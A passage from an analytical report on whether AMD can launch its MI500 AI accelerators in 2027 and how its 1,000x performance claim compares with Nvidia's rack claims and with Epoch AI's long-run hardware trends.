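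Announcing large gains early can make this worse. AMD promised up to 1,000x for the MI500 six months before it launched the MI455X, which gave buyers a reason to skip that chip. Long-term agreements limit the risk, because customers such as OpenAI and Meta have already planned to take several generations, but smaller buyers without such commitments can wait.

### How likely is 2027?

The favorable view of AMD rests mainly on its history in server CPUs. The company largely withdrew from that market around 2010 and lost much of its credibility with data-center customers. Prickett Morgan argues that AMD has since regained that credibility, and calls its roadmaps "absolutely trustworthy". Su reminded the July audience that AMD's share of server CPU sales was close to zero when it decided to return. In early 2026, AMD had a 46% share of revenue from servers with x86 processors, the type that AMD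 and Intel make.

That record shows that AMD can follow a plan for a decade. It is less useful for judging yearly GPU launches, because AMD's CPU generations are further apart. The fifth generation of its Epyc processors came out in October 2024 and the sixth in July 2026. AMD's GPU record is more relevant. The company has met its GPU launch dates since 2023, and the available evidence suggests that it also shipped its first rack on schedule.

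Sceptics can reply that launching a product is different from delivering it. SiliconANGLE's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* (2026) describes AMD's July event as full of benchmark claims and argues that the real test will be how quickly AMD's engineering advances. After a launch, engineers still have to get thousands of racks running reliably at customers' sites, and AMD had only just started this work in November 2026.

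If AMD takes 13 months again, it will launch the MI500 in August 2027. It could take 17 months and still launch in 2027 as promised, but a later launch would delay deliveries too. AMD shipped its first Helios racks for revenue about two months after the launch and expected a substantial increase only in the following quarter. On that pattern, an August launch would bring the first MI500 shipments in the autumn and larger numbers around the end of the year. A launch in November or December would push almost all deliveries into 2028.

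The MI500 should be easier than Helios in some respects, since AMD now has experience with a full rack and is staying with 2nm manufacturing. It will be harder in others, because AMD plans to add optical links and a memory type that was only at the sample stage in mid-2026. The leaked 256-GPU system would also span three cabinets, with more cables and more possible faults than Helios.

Trouble with Helios could still delay its successor, even though separate teams can design the two chips in parallel. AMD probably needs some of the engineers who diagnose faults in Helios racks to work on Helios 500 too, and customers who receive their racks six months late may not have space or money for the next generation on the original date. A slow 2027 for Helios would therefore be more likely to reduce early MI500 sales than to cancel the launch event.

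AMD could also meet its 2027 date by launching the MI500 GPUs before the Helios 500 rack. Its July release gives a 2027 date for the GPUs but none for the rack. The omission may mean nothing, since AMD told investors in November 2025 that its next rack would launch in 2027, and Günsch understood the July roadmap to mean new Helios racks every year. But if the rack were late, AMD could first sell the MI500 in smaller servers, as it does with the MI440X. It would then have kept its promise of a 2027 launch, but it could not deliver the claimed 1,000x gain until the rack shipped.

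## How does the claim compare with Nvidia's claims and with independent measures?

Nvidia's GPUs accounted for more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Like AMD, Nvidia announces each generation with a large multiple, but it usually compares one rack with another.

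### Three claims by Nvidia

In March 2025, Nvidia announced a rack of Rubin Ultra GPUs for the second half of 2027 and said it would be 14 times as fast as the GB300 NVL72, its 72-GPU rack from 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* lists a peak of 15 exaflops in FP4 for the new rack. Dividing that by 14, and then by 72, gives about 15 petaflops for each GPU in the older rack, which is their dense FP4 peak. The 14x is therefore a projected ratio of theoretical speeds, like AMD's 1,000x.

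At the trade show where AMD previewed the MI500, Nvidia said Vera Rubin, its 72-GPU rack for 2026, would have up to 10 times lower cost per token than the previous Blackwell generation. Signal Integrity Journal reprinted the announcement as *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin*. According to an Nvidia datasheet, the comparison is with a GB200 NVL72 rack and uses the Kimi K2 Thinking model with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. AMD later used the same model and token counts to compare Helios with Vera Rubin.

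The GB200 was a convenient baseline because Nvidia was already selling the faster GB300. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $32 billion on GB300 chips and $15.5 billion on GB200 chips in the last quarter of 2025.

In August 2026, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 rack and reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis workload made of recorded coding sessions by AI agents. An agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, so SemiAnalysis emphasizes how well a system stores old caches and moves them between servers. A month earlier, Nvidia had cited a test by the cloud company CoreWeave that found a 10x gain over a Blackwell rack on another model, DeepSeek-R1.

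| | AMD, MI500 | Nvidia, Rubin Ultra | Nvidia, Vera Rubin (January) | Nvidia, Vera Rubin (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | up to 1,000x | 14x | up to 10x | up to 30x |
| Quantity | Peak speed | Peak speed | Cost per token | Throughput per megawatt |
| Units compared | Rack of unknown size, eight-GPU server | 144-GPU rack, 72-GPU rack | Two 72-GPU racks | Two 72-GPU racks |
| Number format | Not given | FP4 | Not given with the claim | Not given with the claim |
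| Basis | Projected | Projected | "Subject to change" | Measured |
| Workload | None | None | Kimi K2 Thinking | AgentX |

AMD disclosed less about the MI500 than Nvidia did about any of these products, and less than it had disclosed for its own 36x claim about Helios. Nvidia published the speed, GPU count and power draw of its Rubin Ultra rack more than two years before the planned launch, so AMD could have done the same.

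Independent tests suggest that some very large multiples are real. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compared Nvidia's Blackwell racks with its H100, a GPU from 2022. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a summary of their results, reports a gain of up to 100x for Blackwell using FP4 over a well-tuned H100 system using FP8, and says Nvidia delivered more than it had promised.

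The same tests also show how much such results depend on software. In multi-token prediction, the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. At 150 tokens per second per user, this technique cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 rack 21-fold, from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no change in hardware.

### Nvidia's plans for 2027 and 2028

Nvidia's GPU for 2027 is Rubin Ultra, with a peak of 100 petaflops in FP4 and 1 TB of HBM4E memory. Nvidia's Kyber rack holds 144 of these GPUs. heise's *Kyber Rack* explains that the trays plug into a midplane, a large circuit board with fixed power and data lines that replaces most of the cables and should shorten installation.

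The names are confusing because Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. In 2025 it called this rack NVL576, after its 576 compute dies, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported "up to 576 GPUs in a rack". By March 2026 the name was Kyber NVL144, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia now uses "NVL576" for a system of several racks with optical links. If the new name counts whole GPUs, that system would have more than twice as many as the leaked 256-GPU MI500 system.

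Nvidia plans a new GPU design called Feynman for 2028, with stacked dies, custom high-bandwidth memory and a new CPU named Rosa. It has also announced a multi-rack version, the NVL1152.

The table compares the 2026 racks and Kyber with the MI500 rack that AMD's claim implies. The last two rows apply AMD's method to each rack, dividing its FP4 peak by the peak of an eight-GPU MI300X platform. The Vera Rubin totals are 72 times the per-GPU figures in *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* (Peddie, 2026).

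| | Helios (2026) | Vera Rubin (2026) | Kyber (planned for 2027) | MI500 rack, if 1,000x holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 144 | not published |
| FP4 peak per GPU (petaflops) | 40 | 50 | 100 | not published |
| FP4 peak per rack (exaflops) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 15 | 10.5 or 20.9 |
| FP8 peak per rack (exaflops) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 5 | not published |
| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB | 1 TB | not published |
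| Against MI300X platform in FP16 | 277x | 344x | 1,434x | 1,000x |
| Against MI300X platform in FP8 | 139x | 172x | 717x | 1,000x |

Nvidia's FP4 figures may not be strictly comparable with AMD's. Rubin's FP4 peak is 2.9 times its FP8 peak, and Nvidia says the chip uses "adaptive compression", which may account for some of the difference.

Even so, the table makes AMD's number look much less unusual. Nvidia could have made a similar claim by comparing Kyber, its 2027 rack, with an eight-GPU H100 server. That server has a dense peak of about 7.9 petaflops in FP16 and twice that in FP8, so Kyber would be roughly 1,900 times as fast using the FP16 figure or 950 times using the FP8 figure. Nvidia announced 14x because it used its latest rack as the baseline.

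### Too late, or in the lead?

In January 2026, TechRadar asked in a headline whether the MI500 would come too late. It argued that Nvidia's partners would start selling Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026, so customers would already be using it at scale when the MI500 arrived. Nvidia seems to have kept to that schedule, since CoreWeave was testing the Vera Rubin rack by July.

AMD's rival to Vera Rubin is Helios, not the MI500. TechRadar earlier called Helios a blueprint rather than a shipping product, but AMD has since shipped it in the same half-year as Vera Rubin. The two racks are close in speed, and Helios has 50% more memory. The year between Vera Rubin and the MI500 is mostly the normal gap between generations.

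Günsch came to nearly the opposite view in July. He thought AMD had a fair chance of leading in 2027, because Feynman isn't due until 2028 and the MI500 would "only" have to compete with Rubin. He also took the change from 1,000x to 2,000x as a sign that the MI500 would improve more than AMD had expected. The change doesn't show that, because AMD had switched from measuring peak speed to measuring throughput.

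Neither article mentions Rubin Ultra, which the MI500 will compete with if both companies keep to their plans. An MI500 rack that just meets the 1,000x claim would be about 30% slower than the 15-exaflop Kyber rack if AMD used an FP16 baseline, or about 40% faster if it used FP8. With 256 GPUs in the rack, each MI500 would need only 41 or 82 petaflops to reach 1,000x, compared with Rubin Ultra's 100, so AMD could have the faster rack even with a slower GPU.

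Günsch's view is more plausible if Nvidia's Kyber rack is late. On 6 July, James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that midplane problems had delayed the rack by a year and that Nvidia had dropped an interim solution after customers objected. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reported that Nvidia denied the delay. A week later Nvidia said "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company had not addressed Kyber.

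Without Kyber, Nvidia could still put Rubin Ultra in its current 72-GPU rack. That would give 7.2 exaflops, less than the MI500 rack needs to reach 1,000x on either baseline, so AMD would have the faster rack on paper if it kept to its own schedule. If most MI500 deliveries slip into 2028, as AMD's record suggests they might, many customers will compare the MI500 with Feynman or a delayed Kyber rack.

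AMD may not need to be ahead of Nvidia to sell the MI500. TBR sees AMD as a credible second source to Nvidia at the rack level, though not yet as a primary platform across a broad range of workloads. A second source needs close enough performance and sufficient supply, which probably matter more to many buyers than which company leads in a given quarter.

### The claim against long-run trends

Epoch AI's estimates of progress in AI hardware are far lower than the 5.6 times a year that AMD's claim implies.

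| | Growth per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's claim for the MI500 | 5.6x | 1,000x |
| Peak performance per chip, since 2015 | 1.6x | 6.6x |
| Peak performance per chip, 16-bit only | 1.36x | 3.4x |
| Peak performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 4.9x |
| Performance per watt | 1.4x | 3.8x |
| Combined performance of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 39x |

The 16-bit figure is from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware* (2024), which gives a doubling time of 2.3 years. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, includes growth in the number of chips sold. Even so, the whole industry's output grew less than half as fast as AMD's claim implies for one product line.

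The gap between AMD's 1,000x claim and Epoch AI's per-chip rates arises mainly because AMD compares a rack with a server, while Epoch AI tracks single chips. Both use peak theoretical performance, so the gap doesn't come from comparing marketing with measured speed.

Number formats explain much of the rest. Rahman holds the format constant at 16 bits. For the per-dollar trend, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 therefore gets the same score in both formats.

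On that measure, AMD's claimed 1,000x gain would be 250x if it compares an FP4 rack with an FP16 server, or 500x if the server's speed is in FP8. If the rack has 256 GPUs, the gain per GPU is 7.8x or 15.6x. That works out to 1.7x or 2.0x a year, only a little faster than the long-run trend of 1.6x. With 72 GPUs, the gain per GPU would be 2.3x to 2.7x a year, which would be exceptional.

AMD's GPUs have recently been getting faster at about that pace. Between the launches of the MI300X in December 2023 and the MI455X in July 2026, peak speed per GPU grew 1.7-fold a year in FP16 and 2.2-fold a year in FP8, partly because AMD put more silicon in each package. Nvidia's GPUs have improved at a similar rate over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, which is a 1.8-fold increase each year for nine years. The GB300 also costs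 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold.

The per-dollar trend averages everything customers bought in a quarter, so a new chip affects it only once it sells widely. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth over the whole period is 36% to 66%. At the top of that range, a dollar would buy 7.6 times as much performance after four years.

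Epoch AI says performance per watt grows 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but those two figures don't match. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), an earlier analysis, gives a doubling time of two years, which does fit 40%. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about 2.4-fold between the MI300X and the MI455X. Helios delivers roughly 1.8 to 3 times as much FP8 performance per kilowatt as an MI300X platform, depending on how much power the rest of the older server draws. In FP16 the ratio is 0.9 to 1.5. AMD's efficiency gains have therefore been roughly in line with the trend in FP8 and somewhat below it in FP16.

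Smaller number formats can't keep raising these multiples for long. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" now that chips compute with four bits. AMD can count the gain from moving from 16 or 8 bits to 4 only once, in comparisons that start with the MI300X. A multiple that starts with the MI455X would have to come from better chips, more chips, or a different measure.

Throughput, the measure AMD chose in July, would need to grow even faster than peak speed, about 6.7-fold a year, to reach 2,000x in four years. Epoch AI has some evidence that inference performance grows faster than arithmetic performance. Its new Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In the year covered by a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.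 Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other gives the gain in inference performance per unit of arithmetic, about 1.8-fold. AMD's best case for the MI455X, 34 times the throughput from 4 times the peak speed, implies an 8.5-fold gain.
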